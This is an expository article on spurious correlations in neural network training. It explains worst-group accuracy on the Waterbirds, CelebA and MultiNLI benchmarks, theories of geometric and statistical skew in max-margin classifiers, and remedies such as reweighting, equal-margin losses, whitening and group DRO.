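# Avoiding spurious correlations in neural network training: theories, tests and remedies

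## What a spurious correlation is and how reliance on it is measured

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but not reliably where people later use the model. The usual example is a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a neural network can classify nearly all of its training pictures correctly from the colour of the ground. It then fails on a cow on a beach. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) mentions a medical case, in which networks for detecting pneumonia relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays instead of signs of the disease.

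The cow on the beach is partly a thought experiment, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) popularized in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, and partly an observation. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran a commercial image tagger on a few photographs of cows. It labelled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For one beach picture, its top five labels included no animal, and for another, the most specific animal label was "mammal". Because a few pictures are only anecdotal evidence, they also measured the effect with photographs from motion-triggered wildlife cameras at 20 fixed sites in the American Southwest. Their classifier mislabelled 19% of new pictures from the sites it had trained on and 41% of pictures from other sites. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at other sites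 was still more than twice as high. Scenery therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, and lighting and camera type also vary between sites.

"Spurious" in this literature does not mean accidental or false. Cows really do stand on grass more often than camels do. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past, which makes the word relative to where the model will be used. The feature that carries such a link is the spurious feature. The core feature is the one that determines the label wherever the model is used: the shape of the animal, in this example. (Some papers say "invariant", "stable" or "signal" feature.) *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) puts the distinction formally. Split the input $x$ into two parts, $x = (x_{\text{core}},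 x_{\text{sp}})$, and write $y$ for the label. Then

$$p_{\text{train}}(x_{\text{core}} \mid y) = p_{\text{test}}(x_{\text{core}} \mid y), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(x_{\text{sp}} \mid y) \neq p_{\text{test}}(x_{\text{sp}} \mid y).$$

Cows look the same in training and in use, but their surroundings change. The training pictures alone don't show which of the two will stay the same, so a person has to supply that knowledge or an algorithm has to infer it from additional information.

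### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization, or ERM. Given $n$ training examples and a loss $\ell$ that measures how bad a prediction is, ERM looks for the model $f$ with the smallest average loss,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

Every example counts the same, and the formula makes no distinction between core and spurious features. Any feature that lowers the average is welcome.

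To test whether a model relies on a spurious feature, researchers group examples by their label and their value of the spurious feature, so two labels and two backgrounds make four groups. The spurious feature agrees with the label in the majority groups (cows on grass, camels on sand) but not in the minority groups. Average accuracy is the share of all examples that the model gets right. Worst-group accuracy is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, and worst-group error is 100% minus that. Average accuracy weights each group by its size, so a group that makes up 1% of the data can change it by at most one percentage point.

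Most experiments on this subject use one or more of three datasets, in the versions that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues set up in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). These datasets are still standard. For example, *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses all three.

Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of existing photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The task is to classify the bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to classify whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to classify whether the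 second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the sentences often used negation to produce a contradiction, so the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" in the second sentence became a cue for that label.

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) lists the size of every group. For each group, the last column below gives the share of training examples with the group's spurious feature value that also have its label.

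| Dataset (training examples) | Label | Spurious feature | Examples | Share with this label, given the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (4,795) | landbird | land | 3,498 | 98.4% |
| | landbird | water | 184 | 14.8% |
| | waterbird | water | 1,057 | 85.2% |
| | waterbird | land | 56 | 1.6% |
| CelebA (162,770) | not blond | woman | 71,629 | 75.8% |
| | not blond | man | 66,874 | 98.0% |
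| | blond | woman | 22,880 | 24.2% |
| | blond | man | 1,387 | 2.0% |
| MultiNLI (206,175) | contradiction | no negation | 57,498 | 30.0% |
| | contradiction | negation | 11,158 | 76.1% |
| | entailment | no negation | 67,376 | 35.2% |
| | entailment | negation | 1,521 | 10.4% |
| | neither | no negation | 66,630 | 34.8% |
| | neither | negation | 1,992 | 13.6% |

A Waterbirds model that ignored the bird and labelled every picture by its background, "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, would be right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95.0%. It would be wrong on the other 240, and its worst-group accuracy would be zero. A second model that used only the bird and made random mistakes on 5% of the pictures in each group would have an average and a worst-group accuracy of 95%, so average accuracy does not distinguish the two models.

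The groups in the Waterbirds test set have different proportions from those in the training set. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a test set with the same proportions would contain too few of them to measure accuracy on that group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, with 2,225 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each. When every test image counts equally, the background-only model scores 50%. For the average they report, they weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, which brings the same model back to 95%.

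The other two datasets have weaker cues, and the Waterbirds calculation does not apply to them. In CelebA, most women, like most men, are not blond, so the best guess from gender alone is "not blond" for everybody. That guess is right 85.1% of the time, the same as the best guess made without gender. Gender can improve a model's accuracy only by shifting the odds when the hair color is otherwise uncertain. In MultiNLI, negation words appear in 7% of the pairs, and the best rule based on them alone is right 38% of the time, against 33% for always giving the same answer.

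The words "majority" and "minority" fit CelebA poorly. If being a woman "agrees" with being blond, then non-blond women are a minority group, even though they are the largest group in the dataset. LaBonte and colleagues instead define minorities by size within each label, which makes the 66,874 non-blond men a minority group. The small group that matters in practice is the 1,387 blond men.

### What training prefers among models that fit

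The theories in the following cases are mostly about which model results from training when many models fit the data, and they use the same few terms.

For a task with two labels, $+1$ and $-1$, a network outputs a single number $f(x)$, called the logit, for each input $x$. The sign of the logit gives the predicted label, and its size gives the confidence. (With three or more labels, there is one logit per label.) The margin of an example with label $y$ is $y f(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with confidence. The logistic loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$, is about 0.69 at margin 0, 0.007 at margin 5, and 5 at margin $-5$. The loss never reaches zero, so gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, can keep enlarging the margins long after every training example is classified correctly.

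A linear classifier computes $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If one linear classifier gets every training example right, usually infinitely many do. The max-margin classifier is the one that separates the two classes with the widest gap. Equivalently, it has the smallest weights, measured by the norm $\|w\|$, that still give every example a margin of at least 1. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that in this case gradient descent on the logistic loss turns the weights towards the max-margin direction, even without explicit regularization. Convergence is extremely slow, so a model trained for a realistic time may still be some way from that direction.

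A model is overparameterized when it is large enough to fit every training example, even those that contradict the pattern it uses for the rest. Two common techniques keep a model from fitting the training data perfectly. Weight decay, also called an $\ell_2$ penalty, adds a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights. Early stopping ends training before the fit is complete, usually when accuracy on held-out validation data is best.

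### Noisy and fully predictive core features

Why would a trained model use the background at all? The answer depends on how much the core feature can do by itself.

Suppose first that it is noisy: the photographs are blurred, say, and the shape of the animal often leaves room for doubt. Then the background supplies information that the shape lacks, and a model that uses both is right more often on data like the training data. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, give a version with one number for each feature. The core feature equals the label plus random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{core}}$. In training, the spurious feature equals the label plus independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{sp}}$. If both labels are equally common, the most accurate classifier weights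 each feature by the inverse of its variance:

$$\text{predict the sign of } \; \frac{x_{\text{core}}}{\sigma_{\text{core}}^2} + \frac{x_{\text{sp}}}{\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2}.$$

With $\sigma_{\text{core}} = 1$ and $\sigma_{\text{sp}} = 2$, the core feature alone gives 84.1% accuracy, and the two features together give 86.8%. If the spurious feature then points to the wrong label as strongly as it used to point to the right one, accuracy falls to 74.9%, because ERM found the best predictor for data that has since changed. A model that ignores the spurious feature gives up 2.7 points of average accuracy on the original data. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) use a noisy core feature of this kind in their simulations in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*.

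Now let $\sigma_{\text{core}}$ shrink towards zero. The weight on the core feature grows without limit, the spurious term stops mattering, and the best classifier simply reads the core feature. This is the fully predictive case, and many of the tasks people care about look like it. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, place both Waterbirds and CelebA here, since the body of the bird settles what kind of bird it is and the colour of the hair settles whether it is blond. Once the core feature is known, the spurious feature adds no information about the label. The best possible predictor on the training distribution is then also the best one on the test distribution, whatever happens to the backgrounds. (This is an idealization. Waterbirds contains some wrong labels, and a network with finite data may not extract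 the shape of a bird perfectly even when the picture shows it.)

A model could reach zero training loss on Waterbirds while ignoring the background, so the usual explanation for reliance on a spurious cue, that it improves prediction in training, does not apply. Yet the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way in 2019 classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average and 60.0% in its worst group. Since many models fit the training data perfectly, the explanation has to lie in what determines which of them training produces.

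In the simplest model of the problem, a preference for the max-margin classifier does not explain why networks rely on the background. Nagarajan and colleagues reduce the task of telling cows from camels to four points. The core feature equals the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and the background is $+B$ or $-B$, usually with the same sign as the label and occasionally with the opposite one. A margin of at least 1 requires $w_{\text{core}} + B w_{\text{sp}} \geq 1$ on the majority points and $w_{\text{core}} - B w_{\text{sp}} \geq 1$ on the minority points. Any weight on the background, positive or negative, makes one of these conditions harder to meet and forces $w_{\text{core}}$ above 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both are therefore $w_{\text{core}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{sp}} = 0$, even if only one example in a thousand is a minority point. Since the max-margin classifier ignores the background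 here, real networks must rely on it because of something the four points leave out.

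## Why linear classifiers use the background even on easy tasks

The four-point example assumes that all cows are equally easy to recognize and that training is unlimited, which gradient descent would need to reach the max-margin classifier. Nagarajan and colleagues show that dropping either assumption is enough for a linear classifier to put weight on the background. When some animals are harder to recognize than others, a classifier often needs much smaller weights to fit the minority group alone than to fit the whole dataset, which they call geometric skew. They use the term statistical skew for the effect that the larger number of majority examples still has on the weights when training stops after a finite time.

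### What makes a task easy

Earlier theories mostly assumed that the core feature was noisy, or more complex than the spurious feature. To rule out these explanations, Nagarajan and colleagues consider only tasks that meet five conditions. For each condition, they also construct a task where a classifier fails only because that condition is broken.

1. The core feature fully predicts the label. Otherwise the background adds information, as with the blurred photographs.
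2. The core feature has the same distribution in training and in use. Suppose the true boundary between the classes is at $x_{\text{core}} = -0.5$, but all training examples lie at $\pm 2$ or $\pm 3$. The max-margin boundary is then at 0. If the test examples lie at $-0.4$ (positive) and $-0.6$ (negative), the classifier gets every positive one wrong, with no spurious feature in sight.
3. Among examples with the same label, the spurious feature is independent of the core feature. If instead $x_{\text{core}} + x_{\text{sp}}$ is always 1 for one class and $-1$ for the other, the sum predicts the label perfectly in training, and the max-margin classifier uses both features.
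4. The spurious feature is a single number with two values in training, $B$ and $-B$. Many weak spurious features can add up to a perfect predictor. The experiment here used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with the task of telling 0–4 from 5–9. Each pixel in an added channel agreed with the label only 55% or 60% of the time in training. When every such pixel pointed to the wrong label, accuracy fell to zero.
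5. The core and spurious features are separate inputs. Suppose instead that the inputs are $x_{\text{core}}$ and $x_{\text{core}} + x_{\text{sp}}$, with $x_{\text{core}} = y$ and $x_{\text{sp}} = \pm 0.5$. The second input always has the right sign, so the max-margin classifier uses it (the weights are 0.8 and 0.4) and thereby becomes sensitive to $x_{\text{sp}}$, even if $x_{\text{sp}}$ has no relation to the label.

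The last of these failures also occurs in a neural network. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to one colour channel of every picture in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and made the line brighter at test time. The accuracy of a ResNet, a standard image network, dropped by roughly 27 percentage points or more, although the line had nothing to do with the class. The accuracy did not drop when they erased the photograph from that channel, so that the line and the photograph no longer shared an input.

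A max-margin classifier can fail even when all five conditions hold. Another MNIST experiment turned each digit into 50,000 random nonlinear features, enough for a linear classifier to fit every training image, and appended a "background" of $+100$ or $-100$. Every test image had the wrong background. Accuracy on these images fell steadily as the agreement between background and label in training rose from 50% to 100%.

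### Geometric skew

A linear classifier that uses only the core features needs weights of some minimum norm to give every training example a margin of at least 1. Each additional example adds a condition, so this minimum norm can only grow or stay the same, depending on the data. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Nagarajan and colleagues found that it kept growing with the number of examples. They do not prove this, but they suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples.

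An example with a single core feature shows why that would matter. An animal in plain view, with a core feature of 1, needs a weight of 1 to reach a margin of 1. A half-hidden animal, with a core feature of 0.2, needs a weight of 5, and the hardest example sets the weight for the whole dataset. Suppose that one animal in 200 is half-hidden, whatever its background. The chance of finding at least one is 99% among 950 majority examples but only 22% among 50 minority examples. The minority group will therefore probably be easier to fit, simply because it is small.

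The max-margin classifier can therefore use smaller weights if it relies on the background as well as the core feature. Suppose $B = 1$, the hardest majority example has a core feature of 0.2, and all minority examples have a core feature of 1. Using the core feature alone requires a weight of 5. With weights of 1.67 on the core feature and 0.67 on the background, the hardest majority example gets a margin of $0.2 \times 1.67 + 0.67 = 1$, and the minority examples get $1.67 - 0.67 = 1$. The norm is 1.8 instead of 5, and no weights with a smaller norm give every example a margin of at least 1. This classifier gets every training example right, and it also correctly classifies a new cow in plain view on a beach. But it misclassifies a half-hidden cow on a beach, whose margin is $0.33 - 0.67 = -0.33$.

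The general result uses two norms. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weights on the core features that give all training examples a margin of at least 1, let $w_{\text{min}}$ be the smallest that do so for the minority group, and let $r = \|w_{\text{min}}\| / \|w_{\text{all}}\|$. A small $r$ means a large geometric skew. In its simplified form, Theorem 1 says that for $B = 1$ the weight of the max-margin classifier on the background satisfies

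$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\leq\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

The proof of the lower bound starts from a particular classifier, with weight 1 on the background and $2 w_{\text{min}}$ on the core features. The background gives each majority example a margin of 1. (The core part must not undo this, so the full theorem requires the minority weights to put the majority examples on the correct side as well.) Each minority example gets at least 2 from the core features and loses 1 to the background. The classifier therefore meets all the conditions, and its norm is $\sqrt{1 + 4\|w_{\text{min}}\|^2}$. The max-margin classifier cannot have a larger norm than that. But if its background weight is below 1, its core part has to supply a margin of at least $1 - w_{\text{sp}}$ on every example, which takes a norm of at least $(1 - w_{\text{sp}})\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. Together,

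$$(1 - w_{\text{sp}})\,\|w_{\text{all}}\| \;\leq\; \sqrt{1 + 4\|w_{\text{min}}\|^2}.$$

When $w_{\text{min}}$ is much smaller than $w_{\text{all}}$, and $w_{\text{all}}$ is large, this forces $w_{\text{sp}}$ close to 1.

The upper bound comes from the minority examples. A positive $w_{\text{sp}}$ lowers their margins by $w_{\text{sp}}$, so the core part must supply a margin of $1 + w_{\text{sp}}$, which requires a norm of at least $(1 + w_{\text{sp}})\|w_{\text{min}}\|$. This norm cannot exceed $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$, because $w_{\text{all}}$ alone meets all the conditions.

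When $r = 0.04$, the lower bound is $1 - 2 \times 0.2 = 0.6$. An example with a margin of 1 on its usual background then gets at least 0.6 of that margin from the background, so flipping the background lowers the margin by at least 1.2, to $-0.2$ or less. When $r = 0.9$, the lower bound is negative and so uninformative, but the upper bound limits $w_{\text{sp}}$ to 0.11. Flipping the background then lowers the margin by at most 0.22, so an example with a margin of 1 keeps at least 0.78. The lower bound is positive only when $r$ is below 0.25, but it could be tighter. If both norms are large, the inequality in the proof gives a bound of almost $1 - 2r$, which is 0.92 for $r = 0.04$.

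Nagarajan and colleagues also tested the effect on data about people's habits and physical condition, using a classifier to distinguish lower from higher levels of obesity. In the original data, public transport use had little relation to the label, and a max-margin classifier got every test example right. They then drew a biased training set in which public transport use agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The max-margin classifier trained on this set was right for 99.5% of the test examples where transport use agreed with the label and 57.2% of those where it disagreed. Slow convergence cannot explain the gap, because this classifier is the endpoint of training.

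However, a positive weight on the background does not always cause mistakes. Puli and colleagues raise this objection to Theorem 1 and give a case where the weight is positive and test accuracy is still 100%. An example with a margin of 5 can lose 1.2 and still be classified correctly.

Their own theorem is about the classifier's mistakes, in a task where the core feature equals the label in every example and the inputs also include many coordinates of random noise. If the minority group is small enough, and $B$ and the number of noise coordinates are large enough, then with high probability $B w_{\text{sp}}$ exceeds $w_{\text{core}}$ and the classifier is right at most half the time on new minority examples. In a simulation with $B = 10$, 300 inputs and 1,000 training examples, about 100 of them in the minority group, the classifier was right on about 90% of new majority examples and 30%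 of new minority examples. It had fitted the minority training examples using their individual noise, which required a smaller weight norm than using the core feature. This classifier had fewer weights than training examples, so the failure doesn't require an overparameterized model.

### Statistical skew

Even without geometric skew, gradient descent gives the background some weight for a very long time. On the four points, let a share $p$ of the examples be in the majority group, and start training with both weights at zero. Nagarajan and colleagues use the exponential loss, $e^{-y f(x)}$, which behaves like the logistic loss once the margins are large and is easier to analyse. At the start every example has the same loss, so the first gradient step follows the average of $y x$ over the data. The core feature contributes 1 to this average. The background contributes $B$ on a share $p$ of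 the examples and $-B$ on the rest, so its weight moves by

$$pB - (1-p)B = (2p - 1)B$$

times the learning rate. With $p = 0.95$ and $B = 1$, that is 0.9 for the background against 1 for the core feature.

Later steps correct this only slowly, because the gradients shrink as the margins grow. For $B = 1$ and very small steps, the weights at time $t$ (the learning rate times the number of steps) have an exact formula:

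$$w_{\text{core}} + w_{\text{sp}} = \ln(1 + 2pt), \qquad w_{\text{core}} - w_{\text{sp}} = \ln(1 + 2(1-p)t).$$

The left-hand sides are the margins of the majority and minority examples. The weight on the background never goes down. It rises towards $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.47 for $p = 0.95$, while the weight on the core feature keeps growing in proportion to $\ln t$. Only the ratio of the two falls:

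| Training time $t$ | $w_{\text{sp}} / w_{\text{core}}$ for $p = 0.6$ | $w_{\text{sp}} / w_{\text{core}}$ for $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The ratio falls as $1/\ln t$, so halving it requires squaring the training time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the last row corresponds to a billion steps.

Theorem 2 extends this to any easy task in which the core features have the same distribution in the majority and minority groups of the training set, so that there is no geometric skew. For a training example, let $q(t)$ be the size of the background's contribution to the logit at time $t$, divided by the size of the core features' contribution. In simplified form, the theorem says that after long enough training

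$$\frac{a}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{1+p}{1+\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \;\leq\; q(t) \;\leq\; \frac{A}{\ln t}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $a$ and $A$ are positive constants that do not depend on $t$. Both bounds are zero at $p = 0.5$, and both grow with $p$.

Statistical skew harms the classifier differently from geometric skew. On the four points, the minority margin is positive from the first step on, so the classifier gets all four right even when the correlation reverses. It fails when the background is also stronger, or the core feature weaker, than in training. For $p = 0.95$ and $t = 100$, a background 2.7 times as strong is enough to outweigh the core feature. The practical effect of statistical skew therefore depends on how far the inputs change.

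Together, the upper bounds in the two theorems imply that a linear classifier on an easy task doesn't rely on the background if neither skew is present. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that the two skews probably account for every way a linear classifier can fail on an easy task. They don't claim this for neural networks.

### Tests on neural networks

Theorem 1 is about the norm of a linear classifier, which has no exact counterpart in a deep network, so Nagarajan and colleagues instead measured how far a network's weights had moved from their initial values by the time it fitted the training set. This distance grew with training set size for a fully connected network on MNIST and for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate. When the learning rate decayed, the distance on CIFAR-10 levelled off, which they attribute to the decay. The growth in distance makes geometric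 skew plausible in deep networks, but the evidence is indirect.

They then added coloured lines to the CIFAR-10 pictures, using a different combination for each of the ten classes. In half of the training pictures the lines matched the class, and in the other half they matched one of the nine other classes, chosen at random. A ResNet trained on these pictures lost at least about 10 points of accuracy when the correlation changed. They attribute the drop to geometric skew, but this training set also has a statistical skew, and the drop alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

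In one experiment on photographs of cats and dogs, 99.9% of the training pictures were tinted blue and the rest, about 20 pictures, were tinted green, regardless of the animal. A ResNet's accuracy dropped by about 20 points or more on test pictures that were all green.

The proposed explanation is a correlation that nobody would see by looking at the pictures. Each picture appears in two color channels. A blue-tinted picture has 95% of its brightness in the blue channel and 5% in the green channel, and a green-tinted picture has the reverse. The sum of the two channels is the original picture, whatever the tint, but blue minus green is a positive copy of the picture in blue-tinted examples and a negative copy in green-tinted ones. A network that learns to recognize cats partly from this difference will do well on nearly all of the training set, and the green-tinted pictures act as the minority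 group. This is consistent with the finding that the drop was smaller when 10% of the training pictures were green. Checking whether the label is correlated with features a person would think of, such as tint, can therefore miss a spurious correlation.

Isolating statistical skew required training sets that differed in the number of majority examples but not in the weights needed to fit the data. Copying majority examples produces such sets. A copy adds no new constraint, so the max-margin classifier stays the same, but it changes the average loss that gradient descent minimizes.

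For MNIST, they took 30,000 digits and made two versions of each, one with the spurious feature that matched its label and one with the opposite feature. These 60,000 examples formed the control set, which had neither skew. They then copied the matching examples until these outnumbered the others 10 to 1, which gave a second set of 330,000. For CIFAR-10, they made ten versions of each of 5,000 pictures, one for each combination of lines. This gave a control set of 50,000, to which they added 405,000 copies of examples whose lines matched the class to make the second set. In both cases, the network trained with the copies relied more on the spurious feature. It lost more accuracy than the network trained on the control set when they changed the feature's strength and its relation to the label.

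On CIFAR-10, even the network trained on the control set was not fully robust. Its training data paired every picture with every combination of lines equally often, so neither skew can explain the remaining sensitivity. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect causes specific to how neural networks learn their internal features.

### Remedies for each skew

The theory suggests different remedies for the two skews. Nagarajan and colleagues propose three, without testing them.

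Oversampling repeats minority examples until both groups count equally. This removes the statistical skew, because the average that gradient descent follows at the start no longer contains a correlation with the background. The geometric skew stays, because repeated examples add no new conditions for the max-margin classifier to meet. Puli and colleagues point out that giving minority examples more weight in the loss has the same effect, and Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues measured this failure of reweighting in large models. Subsampling discards majority examples, which may include the hard ones, so it can change the max-margin classifier. But a model overfits the smaller dataset more easily.

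Weight decay requires no group labels, and it should make gradient descent approach the max-margin classifier much faster, which shortens the long period in which the background keeps its early weight. It cannot remove geometric skew, because geometric skew affects the max-margin classifier itself. The penalty also has to be weak. On the four points, a strong penalty keeps the weights so small that $w_{\text{sp}} / w_{\text{core}}$ stays near its initial value of $(2p-1)B$.

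Puli and colleagues give nearly the opposite account of why weight decay helps. On CelebA, they found that the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay, and that large values did best. They think large values help by keeping the network away from the max-margin classifier. Their evidence is mainly a comparison of two training runs, in which the better network had similar losses on the majority and minority groups. The two accounts are compatible if statistical skew dominates in some datasets and geometric skew in others, but neither paper tests this.

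The proposed remedy for geometric skew is a "balanced" max-margin classifier. It multiplies the margins of minority examples by a constant $c$ below 1 before finding the widest gap, which makes the minority group harder to fit. The method requires group labels and a good choice of $c$. In the example of the half-hidden animals, with $c = 0.2$, minority examples need a margin of 5 where majority examples need 1, and the smallest weights that achieve this are exactly 5 on the core feature and 0 on the background. With $c = 0.1$, the weights are 9.2 and $-0.8$, so the classifier relies on the background again, in the opposite direction. Balancing the margins changes only the classifier that training eventually reaches, and gradient descent can still take very long to reach it. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) develops the same idea of requiring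 a larger margin for one group, together with a loss function that scales the logits differently for each group.

Another approach is to seek equal margins instead of large ones. If the core feature equals the label in every example, a classifier that uses only this feature gives every example the same margin, while any use of the background gives majority and minority examples different margins. Puli and colleagues prove that in their linear task, with fewer inputs than training examples, a classifier with equal margins uses only the core feature. They encourage equal margins with losses that penalize large logits. One such loss, which penalizes the squared logit, raised worst-group accuracy from 70.8% to 80.5% on Waterbirds and from 72.8% to 81.4% on CelebA, averaged over two runs. Training required no group labels, but they used group labels in the validation data to choose the hyperparameters.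 The proof does not cover half-hidden animals, for which the core feature alone gives unequal margins.

The scale of the features matters too. The larger $B$ is, the less weight the background needs to produce a given margin, which favors using it. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* removes this advantage by transforming the features so that every direction has the same variance, then fitting a linear classifier to them. Doing this with a trained network's internal features raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Whitening helps only if the spurious feature has high variance, and it does not address the other causes that Nagarajan and colleagues identified.

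In a 2022 workshop paper, *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva tested whether removing every skew would be enough to make classifiers robust. They built a dataset without any of the spurious correlations between interpretable factors that they could conceive of, but classifiers trained on it still did worse on data from a new distribution than on data from the training distribution. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 control experiment and does not contradict the theorems, which apply to linear classifiers on easy tasks. The dataset may still have contained correlations that are hard to interpret, like the hidden one in the tinted cats and dogs. But the result is evidence against the idea that balancing the data over all the factors people can name will make a neural network robust.

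## Large models that memorize the exceptions

Mistakes on a small group barely affect the average loss, so an obvious remedy is to minimize the loss of the group with the highest loss instead, as group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) does. When Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large networks in 2019, it worked reliably only if they also kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. In a second paper, in 2020, they proposed that this is because a large model can rely on the background and memorize the few pictures where the background is misleading.

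### Minimizing the loss of the worst group

Write $L_g(\theta)$ for the average training loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on group $g$. Group DRO looks for

$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

Training requires the group of every example, but the finished network doesn't.

The maximum is awkward for stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Sagawa and colleagues therefore give each group a weight $q_g$, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and solve the equivalent problem

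$$\min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta).$$

The two problems are equivalent because the sum is largest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Draw a group $g$ at random, and an example from that group.
2. Multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $\eta$ is a small step size. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
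3. Take a gradient step on the example, multiplied by $q_g$.

Suppose four groups start with equal weights, $\eta$ is 0.1, and the loss is 2 in one group and 0.1 in the others. After ten visits to each group, the weight of the hard group rises from 0.25 to 0.69. As its loss falls, the other groups' weights can catch up. An earlier algorithm used only the worst group at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their version takes less than 5% more time than ordinary training. They prove that it converges for convex losses, but the loss of a deep network is not convex.

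Group DRO has difficulty with large networks because they can fit the training set perfectly. When the average loss is zero, the loss on every example is zero, and so is the loss of every group. The network is then already optimal for group DRO, however badly it does on new waterbirds on land. In practice the logistic loss only approaches zero, but the average loss and the group DRO objective still differ very little.

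Sagawa and colleagues tested this with a pretrained ResNet-50 on the two image datasets and the pretrained language model BERT on MultiNLI. The table gives test accuracy in percent. "Strong weight decay" means 10,000 times the usual penalty on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA, and "early stopping" means training for only a small, fixed number of passes through the data.

| Training | Dataset | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | ERM, average | Group DRO, average |
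|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| | CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| | MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| Strong weight decay | Waterbirds | 21.3 | 84.6 | 95.7 | 96.6 |
| | CelebA | 37.8 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 93.5 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 6.7 | 86.0 | 93.8 | 93.2 |
| | CelebA | 25.0 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 91.8 |
| | MultiNLI | 66.0 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 81.4 |

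They summarize the first three rows as showing no improvement from group DRO under standard training. That is true of CelebA and nearly true of MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 16.9 points, even though both networks fitted every training image. The gap is too large to come from the choice of test images, since the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points if the worst group is waterbirds on land, with 642 test images. Differences between training runs could add to that error. The zero-loss argument implies that all perfect fits are equally good for group DRO, but it doesn't rule out such a gap, because the group weights still affect the early steps of training, and so perhaps which perfect fit the network reaches.

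With strong weight decay or early stopping, a network can no longer fit every training example, and the objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Errors on the smallest group raise the average loss least. On Waterbirds with strong weight decay, the ERM network classified only 35.7% of its worst group correctly even in the training set, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. The regularization also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so good training accuracy on a small group carried over to new examples. Without group DRO, regularization lowered worst-group accuracy on both image datasets. On MultiNLI, more weight decay gave similar or worse results, and only early stopping helped.

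Accuracy still fell more from training to test in small groups. In the Waterbirds network trained with group DRO and strong weight decay, the drop was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 point in the largest. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a constant to tune. Group DRO then treats a small group as the worst one until its training loss is well below that of the others. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, where average accuracy fell by 2.9 points, and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

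A simpler alternative is reweighting, which gives every group the same total weight throughout training. With weight decay and stopping time tuned for each method, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for reweighting and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Reweighting therefore achieved most of group DRO's gain over ERM on these image datasets. On MultiNLI, it reached 64.8%, slightly below ERM at 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Fixed weights depend only on group size, and small groups are not always hard to learn. On MultiNLI, reweighting apparently overemphasized the rare group at the expense of the others.

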